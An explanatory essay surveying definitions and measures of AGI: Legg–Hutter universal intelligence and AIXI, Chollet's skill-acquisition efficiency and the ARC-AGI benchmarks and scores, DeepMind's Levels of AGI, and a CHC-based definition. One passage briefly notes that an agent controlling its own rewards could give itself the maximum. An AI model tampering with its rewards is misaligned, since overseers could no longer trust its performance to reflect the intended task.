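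AIXI explores without a separate instruction, because when it compares actions, it counts how trying something unfamiliar could improve its later choices. It stops experimenting once it is sure enough about its environment.

No agent can have a higher Legg–Hutter score than AIXI, because AIXI maximizes the quantity that the score measures. Specialists can still beat it in particular environments. A chess program is built to play chess, whereas AIXI would have to find out that it is playing chess by making moves.

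Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Considering every possible future would also take an impossible amount of computing. Some programs approximate AIXI and get better with more computing power. But Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence.

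A lookup table can also score almost as high as AIXI. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for a version of the measure that gives less weight to later rewards. The table lists AIXI's actions for an opening period, then repeats one fixed action forever. Making the opening period longer can bring the table's score as close to AIXI's as desired. As with Block's machine, all the intelligence went into filling in the table, which in this case required an incomputable agent.

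### The score depends on the computer

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore define complexity relative to a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. There are infinitely many of these machines, and a task that takes a short program on one may need a long program on another.

In the toy case, suppose a different machine gives the three environments complexities of 8, 4 and 1 bits instead of 2, 4 and 8. Environment A then has a weight of 0.0039 and environment C has a weight of 0.5. The specialist scores about 0.513 and the generalist about 0.297, so their order reverses even though both agents behave as before and earn the same rewards.

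A theorem limits how much an object's complexity can depend on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so the complexity changes by at most the length of the translator. That fixed number of bits hardly matters for a very long file, but it can matter a lot in the Legg–Hutter measure, where each added bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. In the toy case, no complexity changed by more than 7 bits, but the weight of C rose 128-fold.

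Leike and Hutter prove that a bad choice of machine can distort the ranking almost without limit. For any rule of behavior that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing", they construct a machine that gives a very high weight to one particular environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives no reward from then on if the agent breaks it. They call the resulting set of weights a "dogmatic prior" because an agent that uses it sticks to an arbitrary rule to avoid "hell", the permanent loss of reward.

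An AIXI with a dogmatic prior never learns that hell isn't real, because the punishing environment and the normal ones produce identical observations as long as it obeys the rule. Leike and Hutter set the weights so that breaking the rule has an expected value below some tiny number ε. AIXI therefore obeys whenever it expects obedience to bring more than ε. For example, if AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits and the rule is a strategy that gets one bit in three right, it will stick to that strategy, even though guessing at random would get half of them right.

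For any AIXI built around one machine, there is another machine on which it scores close to 0 while some other agents score close to 1. Any computable behavior, including doing nothing, can come within any chosen margin of the top score if the machine is chosen to suit it. Hutter, who invented AIXI and co-invented the measure, concludes with Leike that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence and that the score is "entirely subjective".

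Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine, which makes it hard to answer these proofs by excluding the machines they use, which Leike and Hutter call unnatural. Markus Müller tried to define "natural" by how easily each machine can simulate the others, and proved that his method has no solution. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in *Universal Intelligence* that changing the machine could change the ranking. They suggested limiting the choice to very simple machines, and expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents.

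Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. But choosing the standard machine raises the same problem. The restriction also may not exclude the dogmatic machines, since their translators can be short. Leike and Hutter calculate that if ε is one in a thousand, a dogmatic machine needs at most 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. In the other direction, the translator mainly has to describe the ordinary machine and the rule, and a rule such as "do nothing" is very short.

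Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, reply that very powerful agents will do well on any machine if they can practice on sample environments first. Practice would help an agent learn which environments the machine favors, but it would do little for an agent whose prior stops it from experimenting. Leike and Hutter point to a modified AIXI that makes itself explore and eventually does well on any machine. To do so, it has to try actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. The change also improves only the agent and doesn't make the measure more objective.

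The measure could still be useful despite this result. If researchers agreed on one sensible machine, they could compare agents on it, much as universities compare applicants on a shared exam. But the scores would then partly reflect the choice of machine, a kind of choice the measure was supposed to avoid.

### Turning the definition into a test

Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable because finding the shortest program for something means ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, which doesn't have to be a practical test. They compare it with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, though nobody can check for every pattern. If the definition were a fixed list of checks, somebody could build an obviously patterned sequence that passed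 them all.

Legg and Veness built a practical approximation of the measure, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generate random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth that produces random numbers. Each program serves as an environment that reads the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The agent's AIQ is its average reward over many programs. Each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so short programs turn up more often without anyone having to calculate complexity. Half of the programs have their rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

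Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond, and about 90% of programs stay within the limit. The test therefore covers only environments that need little computation to simulate. It still tests general learning, but its environments are small abstract puzzles and its results depend on BF as the reference machine.

### Why the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply

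David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Bruce Edmonds argued that this "no free lunch" theorem makes a universal measure of intelligence impossible.

The Legg–Hutter measure gives more weight to sequences that shorter programs can print. Suppose an agent has seen four zeros and must predict the next digit, which is either 0 or 1. A program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints four zeros and then switches, so the first sequence has more weight and an agent that expects another zero does better. If all sequences counted equally, that agent would do no better than one that expects a 1, because half of the sequences that begin with four zeros continue with a 1.

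Legg and Hutter conclude that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, and they are mathematically right. But they assume that simple environments deserve more weight, and Leike and Hutter's result shows how much depends on what "simple" means. A dogmatic machine also weights environments unequally, but it favors ones in which doing nothing is the best strategy. The usual preference for simplicity is justified because the world people live in has regular patterns that short descriptions capture well.

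### Worlds nobody cares about

Most environments in the sum are unrelated to anything people want done. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the simpler ones. Any single environment above 100 bits does have a weight below 2^(−100). But the number of environments nearly doubles with each extra bit, so the combined weight of the complex ones falls far more slowly than their individual weights, and they may matter more than the objection suggests.

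Supporters of the measure have suggested ways to bring it closer to the real world. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, propose measuring complexity relative to background knowledge such as Wikipedia. Describing an environment that resembles a hospital takes a very long program from scratch, but a much shorter one if the program can look up what hospitals are. Legg and Veness suggest a reference machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, though they found it much harder to develop than a simple one. Genewein and colleagues consider including only tasks of current and future human interest. AIXI would lose many of its guarantees under a strict limit, so they also suggest making the other tasks less probable instead of removing them.

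Any of these changes would make the score more useful for judging real systems, but less neutral, because somebody has to decide what belongs in the background knowledge or which interests count. Leike and Hutter used the same freedom to give a very high score to an agent that does nothing, whereas these changes use it for a sensible purpose.

### An agent outside its own world

The formula treats the agent and the environment as separate things that exchange only actions, observations and rewards. Real agents are part of the world, so their hardware can break, people can copy or change them, and they may be able to interfere with their own rewards. Legg and Hutter note that an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum, and compare this to a person taking drugs. Their formula avoids this problem by making rewards part of the environment.

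AIXI also cannot model itself as part of the world. It considers only computable environments, and AIXI is incomputable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. For the same reason, two interacting AIXIs could not correctly model each other.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their world. These agents form beliefs about whole "universes" that include the agent as well as its surroundings, so each agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. To let such agents reason about one another, the paper uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device.

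Embedding changes how agents behave, for example in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players are identical copies of one AI, an agent that treats its choice as independent of the other player's will defect. An embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether cooperating is the rational choice, and the work of Meulemans and colleagues depends partly on the view that it is. Their work answers the objection that the theory can't describe agents inside their own world, but its agents are as idealized as AIXI.

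### AGI and superintelligence as regions on the scale

*From AGI to ASI* (Google DeepMind, June 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses the Legg–Hutter measure to place the levels of AI on one scale. Genewein and colleagues describe AGI as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is far above that, beyond what large groups of experts can achieve. The scale ends at universal AI, or AIXI, which real systems can approach with more computing power and better algorithms but never reach.

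On this view, AGI and superintelligence are regions of a continuum, like "warm" and "hot" on a thermometer. Genewein and colleagues argue that nobody needs to fix the exact score at which either begins, as long as the two are far apart. This avoids much of the argument about borderline cases. It also allows for systems with uneven abilities, because their overall scores can still rise smoothly. But a single score doesn't show where a system is weak, which somebody deciding whether to rely on the system would need to know.

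Genewein and colleagues also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a finished language model. AIXI is a method of learning, so its counterpart is the model's design and training procedure together. A fair comparison with the trained model would require first giving AIXI the same training data. A specialized system might still do better on a particular benchmark, but AIXI would eventually outperform it as the range of tasks grew.

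The comparison with a thermometer works only if the scale is fixed and people know where humans fall on it. The scale depends on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe a machine for which no agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999, because the first action almost certainly leads to permanent success or permanent failure. That machine is contrived, and a natural one might well give a smooth range. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally, and they base their working definitions of AGI and superintelligence on comparisons with people at tasks people care about.

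Where humans fall on the scale is also unknown. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but they couldn't tell how people would do in more complex ones, since much of the brain is specialized for information from human senses. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as well. The closest thing to a usable test they knew of was José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which grades letter puzzles by a computable form of complexity. Continuing a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. People's results looked reasonable, but the test measures only how well they recognize patterns and has no environment that responds to what they do.

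## Intelligence as learning new skills quickly

The Legg–Hutter measure depends only on what an agent achieves, not on how it became able to achieve it, so a lookup table can score almost as high as AIXI. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by building in their own knowledge or giving it enormous amounts of practice. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks.

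### How developers buy skill

Chollet describes a program that hardly learns. It stores a good action for each of a huge number of situations, and in a new situation it copies the action from the most similar one. With unlimited examples, it could master any video game, but it would be useless at anything its examples didn't cover.

Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked in much the same way. OpenAI's system Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. But it could play only a version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

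Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a grandmaster must have learned it, and somebody who can learn chess that well can usually learn many other things. A chess program may have learned nothing, because its programmers may have built in the skill. Chollet points out that people had taken chess as a sign of general learning ability, and Deep Blue won without any. That is a better reason to stop calling a feat intelligent than the one Minsky suspected people of having, which is that they now understand how it works. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to learn a broad range of new tasks.

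### The parts of the definition

Chollet's definition has four parts: the scope of tasks, the system's priors, its experience, and the difficulty of generalizing.

The scope is the set of tasks used to compare two systems. Chollet rejects a single scale for all possible agents because he thinks human intelligence is specialized. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest algorithms. Chollet recommends comparing machines with people on tasks that people can learn.

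Priors are what a system knows about a task before it starts to learn. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a program that has memorized an encyclopedia has few priors about sliding-tile puzzles. According to Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology, people are born with priors too, including the expectation that objects persist and that other creatures have goals, and some sense of small numbers and basic geometry.

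Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives while it learns. In a course of 100 examples, a fast learner that gets everything it needs from the first 10 gains no experience from the other 90, while all 100 count for a slow learner that needs them all.

Generalization difficulty is how much the final test differs from the practice. Suppose a learner sees two labeled points on a line, "no" at −0.75 and "yes" at 0.15. The shortest rule that fits both is "yes if the number is above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "yes", that rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet picked the numbers to get this result, and other labels would have favored the short rule. But the example shows why he doesn't equate intelligence with finding the simplest rule that fits the data.

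Leaving out some averaging, the score for one task is

value of the task × skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

The full measure averages this over all the tasks in the scope. Priors, experience and difficulty are each measured as a fraction of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough.

Suppose two systems learn to read a new alphabet equally accurately, one from 10 examples and the other from 10,000. In this invented example, the shortest program for the task is 1,000 bits long, and priors and experience are measured as fractions of that length. Each system starts with 100 relevant bits, so its priors are 0.1. The fast learner gets 40 new bits from each example, or 400 in all, so its experience is 0.4. The slow learner absorbs so little that the same information keeps counting as new to it. At an average of one bit per example, it gets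 10,000 bits, so its experience is 10. If the generalization difficulty is 0.5 for both, the fast learner scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1 and the slow learner scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 10), or about 0.05.

The real gap would probably be wider, because a learner that has seen 10,000 examples encounters fewer unfamiliar cases in the final test. An ordinary benchmark would still rate the two systems as equal, and they are equal for somebody who only needs a system to read that one alphabet. The difference matters when the systems have to learn another alphabet, or when only 10 examples exist, as with a very rare disease.

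One objection is that people use "intelligence" for more than fast learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the everyday notion reduces to learning efficiency but accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of it. Someone who learned tax law slowly but now understands it better than anyone else seems intelligent, though Chollet's measure gives little credit for that understanding. Chollet says that other definitions may be valid and that he wanted one useful for research.

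### Adaptation with limited resources

Pei Wang defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. His definition is similar to Chollet's but covers more kinds of resources, since Chollet's formula counts only information. Chollet suggested that researchers could add computation, time, energy and risk, but he thought information was the most useful factor to study at the time.

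In *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Michael Timothy Bennett follows Wang in counting both the examples a system needs and the energy it uses. He calls one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and others too. This rule leaves many pairs of systems unranked, such as a frontier model that proves theorems but misreads simple pictures and a child who can read the pictures but can't prove the theorems.

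Bennett illustrates efficient learning with two people who learn to fix any table from the same three demonstrations. He argues that if one of them learned more efficiently, that person must also be able to fix something the other can't, such as a chair. Bennett sets a higher standard for AGI than Chollet does. He requires an AGI to adapt at least as generally as a human scientist, which includes planning useful experiments and deciding when to stop exploring and use what it has learned.

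Bennett also criticizes Chollet for treating intelligence as a property of software. He thinks it is pointless to score a program alone, because its performance depends on the hardware that runs it and the environment in which it is judged. Chollet's formula also shares a weakness with the Legg–Hutter measure, because the length of the shortest program depends on the choice of reference machine. In practice nobody calculates the formula, and Chollet instead designed a test that follows its principles.

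### The ARC-AGI tests

The test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of colored "before" and "after" grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns "before" into "after" and apply it to a new grid, drawing the answer cell by cell. In one task the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another it is to extend a diagonal line that bounces off a red obstacle.

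To fit the definition, the tasks require only Core Knowledge, which keeps priors equal, and give three examples each, which limits experience. Chollet's team wrote the tasks by hand and kept some of them private, so that developers couldn't prepare for them. A typical person solves an ARC-AGI-1 task in about 30 seconds.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the original benchmark, but its tasks need longer chains of reasoning and take people about five minutes each. For example, a task might include a key that shows which color goes with each number of holes. The test-taker has to read the key, count the holes in each shape, recolor the shapes and then sort them. The average person scores 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

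ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with 135 small video games, described in the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Later levels of each game combine ideas from earlier levels. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one short program could solve two of them, which would mean the games were probably too similar.

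ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions the median successful human needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so the score reflects how much experience of the game the AI needs but not how much computation it uses.

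ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve all the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### The record

The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* with others that ARC Prize published elsewhere. A harness is the software that gives a model memory, tools and instructions during a test.

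| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, developer's own features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
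| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | – | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | – | 100% |

ARC Prize doesn't state on its results page which harness produced the two November scores on ARC-AGI-3. For GPT-6 Astra, it lists the score achieved with the developer's own features, so the November scores probably come from the same kind of harness.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and only 7.8% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Either the games test abilities that the puzzles don't, or developers had found a way to raise puzzle scores through heavy training. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives some evidence for the second explanation. Developers can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the good ones. ARC Prize believes this happened with both earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's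 Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches ARC's color code, although the instructions hadn't mentioned that code.

In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* stated that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were well out of reach. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that six months later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the benchmark's levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game, and acknowledged that this was wrong for frontier models.

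### Whether memory and tools belong to the system

At first, ARC Prize refused to use custom harnesses for its official scores. It had paid researchers to build harnesses for three public games and then tested them on other games. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness contained its builders' knowledge of how to play certain games, so the gain did not show that the model could learn new games quickly.

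OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the official test setup held models back by deleting the private reasoning they write before each move. The model kept only its moves and brief notes, and the oldest of those disappeared as the game went on. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material instead of losing it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

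Chollet accepted much of this. In a reply included in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said harnesses made for the benchmark remain off limits, but general settings available to every customer are fair. ARC Prize now reports two scores. One uses the standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses the "Provider Adapter", which lets each model use its developer's own memory features.

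The choice of harness made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. The improvement on the standard harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, was still very large. The headline overstates the harness's role, because the same kind of memory features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to only 38.3%, even on the easier public games.

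Chollet's formal description of a learner includes an internal state that changes with experience, so memory is part of the system. A harness that deletes the model's reasoning after every move deletes part of that state. The human testers kept their memories, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes.

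Tools are harder to classify. In a third setup, Astra could write and run code, and for the maze game it wrote a maze solver, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It developed these tools from its own play, so they are products of its learning, whereas people designed the Duke harness after seeing some of the games. But the human testers had no computer or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The comparison would be fairer if the testers had a computer and scratch pad too.

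Cost also affects the comparison, especially on Wang's and Bennett's definitions. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game tried, plus $5 per game finished. It estimates that the energy a player's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. The price of a model run includes much more than electricity, so these figures don't measure energy efficiency directly. But they suggest a system can learn from less experience than a person while using far more resources.

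### What a perfect score proves

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". In April 2026, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* stated, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." By September, Astra had closed the gap recorded in the dataset, and some technology executives were calling it AGI. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but not AGI, noting that it had said at the launch that saturating the test wouldn't prove that a system was AGI.

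There are some grounds for calling this a moved goalpost. If scores below 1% were evidence that AGI had not arrived, scores near 100% should at least remove that evidence. Chollet also wrote in 2019 that a human-level solver of his first test could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations, including tasks that normally require human-level intelligence. Several models now score 98.5% on that test. But he called the claim "highly speculative" and compared it to the 1970s hope that a machine able to play chess would have to think.

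The definition itself supports ARC Prize. It covers any skill a human can acquire, so a system falls short if people learn even one kind of skill faster. Success at 55 puzzle games can't show that a system meets the definition. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite endings, while real situations often have neither. The action count also leaves out practice on similar games during training, which Chollet's formula would count against the model. The private games differ from the public ones to limit the effect of such practice, but the score can't show how much of Astra's speed came from it. Some human testers had presumably played video games for years, too.

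ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI is therefore consistent with its definition and its earlier warning. But a definition that no result could satisfy would be useless, and ARC Prize's definition is in some danger of becoming useless if every solved test turns out to have been the wrong test. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.

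ARC Prize is considering future benchmarks for open-ended innovation and for AI that improves itself. Most people would fail both, so a low score would no longer show that a machine learns less efficiently than an ordinary person. A better test of the definition would use an ordinary skill that people learn quickly, such as driving. Most people learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while Chollet cited a 2018 project in which 30 million examples weren't enough to train a network to do it. A fair trial would give a new model the same amount of time and no earlier driving practice.

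## AGI as a match for human thinking abilities

The ARC-AGI tests measure one human ability, learning something new from very little experience. Many researchers think an AGI should also match people at remembering, paying attention, planning, guessing what others are thinking, and whatever else human minds do. A team at Google DeepMind and a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, have each developed a way to grade machines by this standard. DeepMind's team compares a system with people one task at a time. Hendrycks's team starts from the list of abilities that psychologists measure in intelligence tests.

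### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in the position paper *Levels of AGI*, compared nine existing definitions and related ideas, ranging from the Turing test to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's view that the language models of 2023 were already AGI. They concluded that a definition should cover both performance and generality, and that a series of levels would be more useful than a single threshold. They modeled these levels on the ones the car industry uses for self-driving vehicles.

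| Level | Compared with people | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
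| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be ASI) |

The ratings date from September 2023, when the fourth level was still called "Virtuoso". Level 0 covers things that involve no AI, such as calculator software.

A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals were competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated these systems "Emerging AGI". A system can qualify for this rating with broad abilities and roughly the skill of an untrained person, so the name is easy to misread. They think "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most people mean by AGI.

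The levels settle some arguments. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said the models of 2023 were AGI because of their breadth, while others disagreed because the models were unreliable. Both sides could have agreed that the models were Emerging AGI but not Competent AGI.

"Competent" is also a higher standard than it sounds. The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The median adult can't translate Finnish or read an X-ray, but a system competent at those tasks has to match the median person who can. A system that did this for most cognitive tasks would be more versatile than any human. Genewein and colleagues treat their median-human standard as equivalent to Competent AGI, but the two differ for every skill that most people lack.

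### How many tasks are enough

Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark, and they left open which tasks one should include and what share of them a system must pass. They expected that share to be very high but below 100%, since people with general intelligence can't do everything either. They wanted testers to keep adding new tasks, because nobody can list everything a general system might do.

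They also wrote that showing a system is not an AGI at some level "simply requires identifying tasks that people can typically do" but the system can't do adequately. That rule is hard to combine with a threshold of "most tasks". Suppose a system beats the median skilled adult on 95 of 100 tasks but fails the other five, which include counting the people in a photograph. It meets the threshold, but a critic can point to things that nearly everyone can do and it can't. Frontier models' abilities are uneven enough for this to happen often.

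A later paper from the same laboratory, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), takes the stricter side. It describes a system's AGI level as the floor of its general abilities, with its strengths as spikes above that floor. It warns against watching only the floor, because a system with a low floor and a spike in software engineering could change an industry, or speed up AI research, long before it qualified as an AGI.

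Critics have also objected to how the levels treat generality. The table has five grades of performance above level 0 but only two of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that breadth also comes in degrees, and they use five grades of breadth. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe these grades as part of a survey of ways to evaluate AI agents.

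The narrow column includes systems that differ in breadth. Deep Blue played only chess, while AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Morris and colleagues would also put a fully self-driving car there, although it has to cope with snow, roadworks and children chasing balls. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish between such systems because they want to match oversight to each one. They profile AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools and Waymo's self-driving car on four dimensions: generality, autonomy, the complexity of their goals, and efficacy, which is roughly how much a system can affect its surroundings.

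The objection is correct but minor. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given threshold, and that range can be wide or narrow. They could add columns to the table without changing anything else, but each new column would need a boundary, and they have not yet defined the boundary between the two existing columns.

### Judging by results

All these comparisons concern what a system can do and ignore how it does it. Morris and colleagues argue that a definition requiring consciousness or understanding would be impossible to apply, because researchers have no agreed way to test a machine for either. They also argue that requiring a brain-like design would be arbitrary, since modern language models perform well without learning the way people do, and that a system's effects on the world depend on its abilities, which are much easier to measure.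 They allow that research into the inner workings of models may one day make it practical to measure process as well.

Chollet would answer that results alone can't distinguish intelligence from skill that developers have produced by supplying enough data. Morris and colleagues partly address this by including the ability to learn new skills among the tasks. They consider this ability essential to generality because developers can't prepare a system for every possible use. They also want tests of whether a system can tell when to ask for help and work out what people are thinking. Their definition, however, leaves open how much a system's other successes count if it learns slowly.

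"Levels of AGI" does not require a system to do physical tasks, though it counts that ability as a bonus. A system qualifies if it is able to do the required tasks, whether or not law, cost and safety allow people to use it for them. The paper therefore grades autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works alone. People could build an AGI and still decide to use it only as a tool.

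### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll.

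CHC rests mainly on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together across many people. For example, people who know many words also tend to know many facts, and this link is stronger than the one between vocabulary and speed at matching symbols. Psychologists infer from such patterns that vocabulary and factual knowledge belong to one broad ability and symbol matching to another.

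The theory has three layers, the lowest of which contains dozens of narrow abilities. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as acquired knowledge, memory, processing speed and "fluid" reasoning, which means solving problems that knowledge alone can't solve. The top layer is general intelligence, or *g*. Fourati (2025) notes in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that nearly all major IQ tests have adopted this approach over the past three decades.

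Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10% of the total score, and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. They divided each ability into smaller parts. For example, the 10 points for long-term memory storage are split into 4 for linking unrelated pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for remembering things exactly. They scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

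| Ability (10 points each) | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense and facts about the world | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Changing and reversing a list of numbers | 2 | 4 |
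| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Thinking of many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape in the mind | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Writing down speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a sound or picture | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points in about two years. Ten of those points came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Another 17 came from reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning. Neither model could retain new memories between conversations as the tests require, and neither earned any of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts.

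The project's website still named only these two models in August 2026, and nobody appears to have published scores for the frontier models of 2026. Some of the gaps have probably closed. GPT-5 missed 3 reasoning points, 2 for working out rules from examples and 1 for discovering an unstated rule from feedback. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 test similar abilities, and the best models of late 2026 do very well on both. But adding those 3 points to GPT-5's score would only bring it to 60%.

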